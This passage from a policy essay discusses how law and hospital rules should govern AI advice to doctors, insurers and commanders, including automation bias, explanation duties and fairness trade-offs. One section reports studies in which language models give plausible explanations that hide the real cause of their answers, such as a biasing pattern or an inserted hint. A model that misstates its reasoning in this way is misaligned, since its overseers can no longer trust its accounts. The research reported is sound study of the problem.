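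Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can ask about it. They say we would not allow the doctor in charge simply to adopt that diagnosis. This is plausible if someone else is available to ask. If nobody is, and the colleague was usually right in such cases, following the diagnosis may be the most responsible choice. Kempt and Nagel accept something close to this for places without doctors, where they think the need for care can outweigh the concern about responsibility.

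The rule also has practical gaps. It works for yes-or-no questions, because a third opinion always produces a majority, but three opinions on an unexplained fever may produce three diagnoses. It also doesn't catch errors that the doctor and the AI share. One of the draft Australian military procedures calls in a second officer when a measure such as expected civilian harm exceeds a threshold, which would catch some dangerous shared errors but miss disagreements below the threshold.

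Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, doctors remain the "exclusive bearers of responsibility". This is fair to a doctor who reached her own diagnosis and had the AI confirm it, since she would have made the same mistake without it. The rule is harder to defend when the AI's advice changed her mind. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, argue that doctors can't properly account for conclusions when they can't follow how the software reached them, and that they have no control over misconduct during its development. A second doctor who checks the diagnosis still can't check the training data.

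### What the third reader adds

To see how much the rule could help, suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 100 of which are positive. The doctor catches 80 percent of the positive scans and the AI catches 90 percent, and each wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 900. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to misread a scan because the doctor misread it.

| Doctor and AI | Positive scans | Negative scans |
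|---|---|---|
| Both flag the scan | 72 | 9 |
| Only the AI flags it | 18 | 81 |
| Only the doctor flags it | 8 | 81 |
| Neither flags it | 2 | 729 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 26 positive scans and 162 negative ones, so a third reader has to look at 188. If she is as good as the doctor and her errors are also independent, she misses a fifth of the 26, or about 5, and wrongly flags a tenth of the 162, or about 16. With the errors that the doctor and the AI share, the totals are about 7 missed cases and 25 false alarms. The next table compares this with other ways of deciding. Its last column counts human readings beyond one per scan.

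| How the hospital decides | Missed cases | False alarms | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's answer prevails | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| The AI's answer prevails | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| A flag from either is enough | 2 | 171 | 0 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 7 | 25 | 188 |
| Two doctors read every scan without AI, and a third settles disagreements | 10 | 25 | 1,194 |

The third reader makes the largest difference to false alarms. If a missed case is far worse than a false alarm, a hospital might still prefer to act on any flag, since that misses only 2 cases. Compared with using two doctors, the AI saves labour by replacing the second doctor's reading of every scan, and the result is slightly better because the AI in this example catches more cases than a doctor does.

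Most of this improvement depends on the doctor and the AI making independent errors, and automation bias makes their errors coincide. Suppose the doctor sees the AI's answer before giving her own, and goes along with it on half of the scans where she would otherwise have disagreed. The third reader now receives only 94 scans. The hospital misses about 9 cases and raises 58 false alarms, so half of the improvement over the AI alone is lost. If she goes along with the AI on 80 percent of those scans, four-fifths of the improvement is lost, and the hospital misses about 9.4 cases and raises 77 false alarms.

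The third reader can cause the same loss. If the first doctor works independently but the third reader knows which answer came from the AI and adopts it half the time, the totals are the same as when only the first doctor does this. If both do it, only a quarter of the improvement remains. The third reader should therefore see the scan without knowing which answer came from the AI.

The doctor and the AI can also make errors on the same scans because some scans are hard for everyone. Suppose the doctor still misses 20 positive scans in total, but these include 8 of the 10 that the AI misses, instead of 2. The rule then misses about 11 cases, slightly more than the AI alone, although it still removes most of the false alarms.

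Kempt and Nagel's order of work protects against automation bias because the doctor gives her own answer before she sees the AI's. Answering first made the veterinary radiologists disagree with the AI more often. When a third reader is available, that extra disagreement is useful because it sends more of the doubtful scans to that reader. Answering first may also help the doctor in court, given how mock jurors responded to double reading.

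### When only a person may refuse

An insurer reviewing treatment requests can harm patients mainly by refusing treatment. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, therefore treats approvals and refusals differently. Insurers may use software in their reviews, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme planned a similar division.

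The law followed allegations that human review had become a formality. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out claims in which the test or treatment did not match the insurer's list for the diagnosis, and the doctors reportedly signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it used the program after patients had received their treatment. Patients sued in July 2023, and a federal judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025.

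A rule that only a doctor may refuse would not have stopped this by itself, because a doctor signed each refusal. The requirement to consider the patient's own history matters more, because nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. A record of how long each review took could therefore be enough to show that the insurer broke the law. But the law sets no minimum time, and a regulator would find it harder to challenge a review that took two minutes.

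The best-known lawsuit concerns UnitedHealth and a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports their allegation that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions.

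The 90 percent figure covers only patients who appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so social media posts are wrong to call it the AI's error rate. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, patients appealed about 2 of every 1,000 refusals and won nearly all of those appeals, but nobody knows how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong.

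The judge dismissed several claims in February 2025 but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict, Zachary reports. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, calls the case one of the most important fights over health insurance in the country. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Patients have filed a similar suit against the insurer Humana.

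California's law would not have protected these patients even if it had been in force, because they had Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that the federal government funds mainly for older people, and federal law overrides most state rules on them. Federal regulations require these insurers to base refusals on the individual patient's circumstances.

Under the California rule, the insurer answers to state regulators for how it reviews requests, and the doctor who signs a refusal puts her professional judgment behind it. This arrangement is reasonable if she is free to disagree with the software. The journalists who first reported on nH Predict wrote that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's predictions. A reviewer with such a target can easily refuse care but risks her job if she approves more, so whoever set the target should bear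 most of the responsibility.

The same idea applies to other decisions in which one kind of error is much worse than the other, but not to the radiologist's decision. For a commander, the dangerous act is approving a strike, so only a person should be able to approve one, but a software warning could be enough to pause it.

### The doctor as pilot in command

Rules for settling a disagreement are of little use if the person no longer has the skill to disagree well. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by doctors and flight-safety staff at Lufthansa, would make the clinician the "pilot-in-command" and the AI a "digital copilot". The clinician would make the final decision, and the hospital would have to keep her skilled enough to make it.

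Pilots keep up their manual flying by switching off automation on routine flights, when the weather is good or the workload is low. Ong and colleagues suggest that doctors should similarly do a minimum amount of work without AI, and cite the decline in unaided colonoscopy as a warning. The hospital would use the results of this unaided work to check whether a doctor's skill was slipping. Few hospitals do this now. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its images, but most specialists face no comparable test after passing their final exams.

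Unaided work leads to more errors if the AI is good. In the example of the 1,000 scans, a doctor reading alone misses 20 percent of positive cases, compared with about 7 percent when a third reader settles disagreements. If she read one scan in twenty alone, the hospital would miss about two more cases in every 3,000 scans. The hospital could avoid this by running the AI after she had recorded her answer, which would let her practice reading alone while still having every scan checked.

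Ong and colleagues also propose that hospitals rehearse failures. European rules require airline pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Doctors would similarly practise on simulated cases in which the AI gives bad advice, to learn when to trust, question or override it, and would discuss their decisions afterwards. Hospitals that use AI routinely could also hold unannounced "surprise breaks", during which staff have to work without it. Ong and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often clinicians and the AI agree. In the example, a hospital should see about 188 disagreements in 1,000 scans. If it saw only 90, the doctor might be copying the AI, or the same scans might be difficult for both. Having the doctor read scans without the AI could show which.

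Their rule for a doctor who no longer understands what the system is doing also comes from the cockpit. Pilots in this position reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off, and fly manually until they understand the situation again. The radiologist might first hide the confidence score, then hide the marks on the image, and finally read the scan alone. A language model is harder to handle in this way because its mistakes can sound as confident as its correct answers. Landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them, but nobody yet knows how to set comparable limits for a language model.

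These measures are borrowed from aviation, and hospitals have not yet shown that using them together reduces errors. Aviation also doesn't always let the pilot decide, as the rule on collision avoidance shows. Giving a doctor the final decision helps little if the doctor can't tell when a more accurate AI is wrong. Practice with AI failures might help, and a hospital could test this by comparing doctors' overrides before and after the training.

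Ong and colleagues hold the clinician accountable for the overall judgment, but say that accountability "cannot rest with clinicians alone" and must extend to developers, safety engineers and institutions. These positions are compatible only if the hospital prepares its clinicians for that responsibility. A radiologist who has had regular unaided practice and has rehearsed the software's typical failures can fairly be held accountable for rejecting a correct flag without a good reason. If her hospital provided neither but its protocol still gave her the final say, the hospital should be accountable for that.

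## What must the AI explain to the person who decides?

Practice prepares a radiologist for the software's failures in general, but she still has to decide whether to trust a particular flag. A mark on the scan shows where the software found a bleed but not why, and she may want a reason before she changes her mind. Most rules on AI advice call for some kind of explanation, but what makes an explanation good depends on who will use it.

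The radiologist would have ninety seconds to read the explanation and decide how far to trust this flag. She needs a reason she can compare with the scan. She also needs to know how often flags like this one are right, and whether anything was wrong with the image, for instance because the patient moved.

The man's family needs grounds for a challenge. A colour map of the scan would mean little to them, but a plain statement that the software flagged a bleed and the radiologist rejected it could help them start a claim. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations must let people effectively challenge decisions made with AI.

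An investigator mainly needs a record of the scan, the software version, what the screen showed and when. With a working copy of that version, the investigator can rerun the case, changing one thing at a time to find out what the flag depended on. Such records have to be planned. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines two checklists for governments that buy AI. One, from the World Economic Forum, calls for a log of a system's development, testing and introduction. The log can present information differently to different users. A hospital would also have to log individual decisions.

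### The American test

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions in the statute, all of which the software must meet:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
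3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

The radiologist's software analyses scans, so it fails the first condition and remains a device however well it explains its results. The fourth condition matters for software that works from written records, such as a program that suggests cancer drugs.

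The FDA's nonbinding guidance, dated 29 January 2026, recommends ways to meet the fourth condition. Under the guidance, the maker should state who the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies, and identify any groups of patients for whom it is untested or unreliable. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected data. In one FDA example, a program ranks approved cancer drugs by their results in a database of studies. It explains the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient and gives the doctor the full reports.

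A doctor can use this information only if she has time to read it. The FDA therefore considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth condition, and notes that urgency makes automation bias worse. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many situations in health care. If armies had a similar test, software that advises a commander with ten minutes to decide would probably fail it.

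A weakness of the test is that it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether people can use the information, but the statute doesn't require anyone to show that doctors who have it catch more wrong recommendations. Software that meets all four conditions still avoids FDA device review. The law in effect substitutes the doctor's review for the regulator's, which makes sense only if explanations help doctors find errors.

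### The European duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Figures for particular groups of people are required only "when appropriate". The duty to explain is weaker than the duty to report accuracy, because information about how the system can explain its output is required only "where applicable".

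Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy that wording, but even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial followed bad advice.

Article 26 requires a hospital that deploys a high-risk system to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when AI assists in decisions about them. Six months is short for an investigator, because a malpractice claim can easily arrive later.

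Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes software for emergency triage. AI in medical devices belongs to a separate group, according to the National Law Review, so the dead man's family probably could not use Article 86 to ask about the flag.

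In July 2026, an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed most of these duties.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the Act |

Article 86 applies from August 2026. Article 113 sets that date for the whole Act except where it gives another, and the amendment gives no other date for Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. But the rules that classify an Annex III system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

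The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs its software in the spring of 2028 could use it unchanged for years without the duties applying.

None of this helps the commander, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains. Recital 24 of the Act justifies the military exclusion partly by saying that defence policy is subject to public international law, but that law doesn't specify what the commander's software must tell him.

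### What explanations do in experiments

Both sets of rules assume that people decide better when they can see the basis of the advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested this by giving 457 hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients who had severe trouble breathing. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw an AI's predictions for some of the cases, and half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were coloured maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI.

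Some of the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The map would then highlight something irrelevant to pneumonia, such as bone, which should have warned the clinicians. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73.0 percent of the time.

| AI predictions | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
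|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, and the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. About two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI could be biased in this way, so they may not have known what to look for even though the evidence was on their screens.

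A mark around the suspicious spot, like the one on the radiologist's scan, is also a kind of explanation. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the spot marked, and others saw a comparison with similar earlier cases. The mark made correct advice more persuasive, and physicians who saw it were right 92.8 percent of the time, against 85.3 percent for those who saw the comparison. But it didn't help them recognize wrong advice, which left them right only 23.6 percent of the time, against 26.1 percent with the comparison.

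Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which seems closer to what a colleague would do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested how such explanations affected 308 members of the public. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

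*The Effect of Medical Explanations from Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions in Radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists were most accurate when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was 12.2 percent higher than without AI and 7.2 percent higher than with only a diagnosis, and they also did better than radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped the radiologists notice the model's mistakes. This is plausible because a radiologist can check each step against the image, whereas most people who ask a model a general knowledge question have nothing to check its reasons against.

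An explanation is most likely to help when it contains something the reader can check. The traffic-light ratings that Qazi and colleagues tested in 2026 gave no reasons, but they helped doctors by flagging which recommendations to check.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Coloured maps can look informative without reflecting what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's internal settings with random numbers. Some methods for making the maps still produced almost the same results, apparently because they mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture.

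A language model writes its explanation the way it writes any other text, which does not guarantee that the explanation describes how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions. They justified wrong answers with plausible reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

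Models trained to reason at length before answering are better at reporting their real reasons, but not reliably so. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Newer models have replaced all of these, but developers still can't guarantee that a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

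How much it matters whether a model's stated reason is the real one depends on who is reading. Suppose the stated reason for flagging a scan is a bright crescent along the skull, but the model actually responded to a label that the emergency department's scanner prints on its images. If the radiologist looks and finds the crescent, she has good evidence of a bleed. The stated reason is useful to her as a suggestion about where to look, even though it didn't cause the flag. An investigator who wants to know why the software keeps raising false alarms needs the real cause, and would learn more by removing the label and running the scan again.

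### A move nobody can follow

Sometimes the person can't check the AI's reason at all. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* gives an example from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the expert commentators, and AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move proved decisive, but Fan Hui, a European champion who was judging the match, later recalled thinking that it was simply a bad move.

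Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects it from AI that advises military headquarters. Officers would normally send infantry into a town because tanks are vulnerable in streets. A system might recommend tanks because it has calculated that the streets are almost certainly empty and that speed will decide the battle, but the commander may never see that calculation. If he accepts only plans he understands, he gives up the plans an enemy is least likely to expect.

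Simpson argues that the commander has only the system's general reliability to go on, and that the people who tested and approved the system had the job of establishing it. If he follows the instructions for using the system, he deserves neither blame when a plan fails nor praise when one succeeds. Responsibility moves to the institutions that authorise and regulate the system. There may be nobody to blame, provided the expected benefits of using the system justified the risk to innocent people.

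Simpson then considers an objection from medicine. Patients may want to understand a recommendation even if that means somewhat worse health, and he accepts that they are entitled to choose this because the risk is theirs. A commander, however, takes risks with the lives of troops and civilians. Simpson concludes that if the armed force knows the AI's plans achieve more with less risk to these people, the commander has a duty to follow the plans whether or not they are explained.

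Much depends on the word "knows". AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned from 4.9 million games against itself, with fixed rules and a clear winner each time. But Simpson himself points out that training never pits an army against its actual enemy, who also adapts once the fighting starts. So the evidence for a duty to follow the AI will often be weak.

Overall reliability may also be the wrong figure to give the commander. Suppose a system makes 900 ordinary recommendations, of which 95 percent are sound, and 100 surprising ones, of which only 60 percent are sound. The system is right 91.5 percent of the time overall, and a commander who knows only that figure will trust its surprising plans far too much. An army could measure reliability separately for the two kinds in exercises by first asking experienced officers which plans they would have rejected.

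A surprising plan can also rest on ordinary facts. The commander may be unable to follow the calculation that favours tanks, but if the system shows that the plan depends on the streets being empty, he can send a drone to look. Checking facts is even more useful for targets, because he can look for evidence of whether a building is an enemy command post without knowing how the software reached its answer. The law also gives him his own duty to verify the target, which the people who approved the software can't take over.

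### Tested reliability instead of explanation

If explanations are often unhelpful and sometimes untrue, a rule could require proof that the system works instead of explanations. Alex John London argues for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They rely on trials that show what the drugs do. London thinks medicine should treat AI the same way, because medical theories about causes have often been wrong and requiring explanations could keep a more accurate system from patients. The results of Jabbour and colleagues support him, since better testing would have protected clinicians from a biased model more than the maps did.

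A common argument for requiring explanations is that they can reveal problems that tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals had put those patients straight into intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home could have killed them. The most accurate model, a neural network, had probably learned the same pattern, which would have improved its score in tests on more of the hospitals' records. The researchers decided that the network was too risky to use.

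A trial on real patients might have exposed the problem, but only after some of them were harmed. Unlike lithium, software can also change overnight when its maker updates it, so last year's trial is a poor guide. These are reasons to have specialists inspect a model before a hospital uses it and to test it again after each update. There is less reason to make the radiologist study an explanation for every scan, because she has neither the time nor the data to find such a fault.

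Reliability figures also can't fully replace an explanation for the patient. Someone harmed by a system that is right 95 percent of the time already suspects that his case was among the other 5 percent, and he needs to know what happened.

### A sample clause

A rule could therefore make reliability the main thing that the radiologist learns, require that any reason be one she can check, and leave the fuller account to the people who come later. It would not ask her to know how the algorithm works inside, only how it behaves, which is close to what Ong and colleagues' flight rules call "operational understanding". For software that looks for bleeds on head scans, a hospital might write:

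1. Before a radiologist first uses the software, and after every update, the hospital gives her its miss rate and false-alarm rate on the hospital's own scans, with separate figures for patients who take blood thinners.
2. Once she has recorded her own reading, the software shows her any spot it has marked, the share of past flags with that score that proved correct, and any fault in the image. If it gives a reason, the reason must name something she can look for on the scan.
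3. Within 30 days of a request, the hospital tells the patient or his family in plain language whether software read the scan, what it reported, what the radiologist decided and why, and how to get an independent reading.
4. For ten years, the hospital keeps the scan, both readings, everything the software displayed, the times, and a working copy of that version of the software, and it opens them to any authorised investigator.

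An army would find the second item difficult to copy. If 87 of 100 past targets with a given score proved genuine, the true rate could still be about 7 points higher or lower, and armies seldom learn whether 100 buildings they struck were genuine targets. Before approving a strike, the commander should instead be given the two or three facts the recommendation most depends on, with the source and date of each. For the school in Minab, that list would have included the age of the label.

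## How would a fairness requirement be written into the rules?

A reliability figure can be accurate for a hospital's patients as a whole but misleading for every group among them. A rule could require the tool to be fair to each group, but it would have to specify which definition of fairness applies, because there are several and one tool can rarely meet them all.

Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic tool on two groups of 1,000 patients each. In the first group 20 percent are ill, and in the second 5 percent. In both groups the tool catches 90 percent of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy ones.

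| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Flags that are right | 69% | 32% |
| Unflagged patients who are ill | 2.7% | 0.6% |

The patients might well call this fair, since an ill person has the same chance of being caught in either group. But a flag is less likely to be right in the second group. If the hospital tells the doctor only that 56 percent of all flags are right, she will trust the tool too little for the first group and too much for the second. If she learns from experience that most flags in the second group are false, and starts dismissing half of them unread, she will catch only 22 or 23 of that group's 50 ill patients. The two groups would then get unequal care even though the tool's error rates were still equal.

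The hospital could instead require flags to be right equally often in both groups. The tool would then have to be right 69 percent of the time in the second group, so if it still caught 45 ill patients there, it could wrongly flag only 20 of the 950 healthy ones. A healthy patient in the first group would be nearly five times as likely to get a false alarm as one in the second. Making a tool that much more accurate for one group is usually impossible, so the hospital would probably have to raise the threshold for the second group and miss more ill patients in that group.

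### Why the definitions conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is not a defect of particular tools. They considered three conditions for a score that estimates how likely something is, such as illness:

- Scores mean the same thing in each group. Of the people given a score of 30 percent, 30 percent turn out to be ill.
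- Ill people get the same average score in both groups.
- Healthy people get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if illness is equally common in both groups. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of illness. The proof covers any way of producing scores, so a hospital can't avoid the conflict by replacing the software with a doctor.

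Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses a version of the conflict as a formula:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of the group who are ill, and V is the share of flags that are right. If two groups have the same V and miss rate but different values of p, their false-alarm rates must differ.

Her own subject was COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that the label was equally reliable for both races, and both claims were right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, if the label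 were equally reliable and the miss rates equal, that difference alone would make the false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

A drafter can use the formula to check whether a requirement is achievable. If the hospital wanted at least half of the flags in every group to be correct, a tool that catches 90 percent of people who are ill could wrongly flag no more than 4.7 percent of healthy people in the second group. The tool in the example wrongly flags 10 percent of them, so it would fail.

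A minimum standard for every group is often a better requirement than equality between groups. A hospital could equalise its miss rates by making the tool worse for the group it serves best, which would help nobody. It would do better to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for every group, and to tell the doctor how reliable flags are in each. Kleinberg and his co-authors do not recommend any one definition of fairness, and a court or a hiring department might reasonably choose differently from a hospital.

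The rule also has to name the outcome the tool should predict. Shen and colleagues describe healthcare algorithms that predict patients' costs without bias but are then used to estimate how ill the patients are. Minority patients with less access to care have lower costs, so the software makes them look healthier than they are. A tool could pass every fairness test on costs while the sickest of these patients went without extra care.

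### A duty on hospitals

American law puts a duty on the people who use the advice. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to decision tools. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) prohibits health providers and insurers that the law covers from discriminating through these tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

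*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to providers, explains what might count as reasonable. A hospital could ask vendors which inputs their tools use, read the published research, audit the tools in real use and train staff to override and report suspect results. The office would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. It would also consider whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customised it.

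One of the letter's examples is an equation for kidney function that gives different results depending on whether the doctor enters "Black" or "non-Black". Research has linked the equation to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. The hospital can switch to a newer equation that leaves race out.

Discrimination is harder to find when a tool's inputs don't include traits such as sex or race. Suppose the radiologist's software misses more bleeds in women than in men. It receives only a scan, with no entry for sex, so the second and third duties may not apply to it, although the general prohibition does. The same problem arises with the letter's example of pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients of color even though nobody enters the patient's race. The rule also doesn't specify a measure of fairness. In the two-group example, a hospital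 could defend the tool by citing its equal error rates, even if a patient in the second group objected to the 32 percent.

The rule on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists those parts, which do not include this rule, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

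A later change may still weaken this requirement. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 defines racial discrimination by reference to Title VI, so officials or courts could start to interpret the two the same way. A patient would then find it hard to challenge a tool that worked badly for one race if nobody had intended it to.

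Enforcement was already uncertain. The American College of Radiology reported in 2025 that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised, which made the department's intentions less clear.

### A duty on developers

The EU's AI Act puts more of the work on the company that supplies the system. According to *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate it. A recital calls for data that are representative and as free of errors as possible, and warns of feedback loops, in which a system's output influences the data it later learns from. These and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

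A developer is much better placed than a hospital to examine training data, but it may not know which patients the hospital treats, what threshold the hospital chose or how its doctors respond to a flag. Canada's directive on automated decisions in government, which Shen and colleagues examine, requires departments to develop processes to test the data for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes on a schedule afterwards. Monitoring is fairly easy for groups that someone has already thought of, but it is harder to know what to record now so that an unforeseen group, such as older women with a particular disability, could contest its results in five years.

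The Act's other safeguard is human oversight. According to *Better together*, an article on fairness under the Act, oversight is primarily meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For oversight to work against discrimination, the person overseeing the system has to correct its unfair advice without adding unfairness of their own.

### Do people correct unfair advice?

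In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do as many sums as they could in five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower.

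They then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Hiring professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums, and bankers earned more if an applicant they chose had repaid more. The researchers randomly assigned each professional no AI, a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, or a "fair" AI that did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

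Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, because people still chose partly by their own preferences, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Ignorance can't explain this result, though it may explain why the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial failed to correct a biased AI. A warning label, such as the bias flag in the draft Australian procedures, may therefore achieve little unless it comes with instructions on what to do next.

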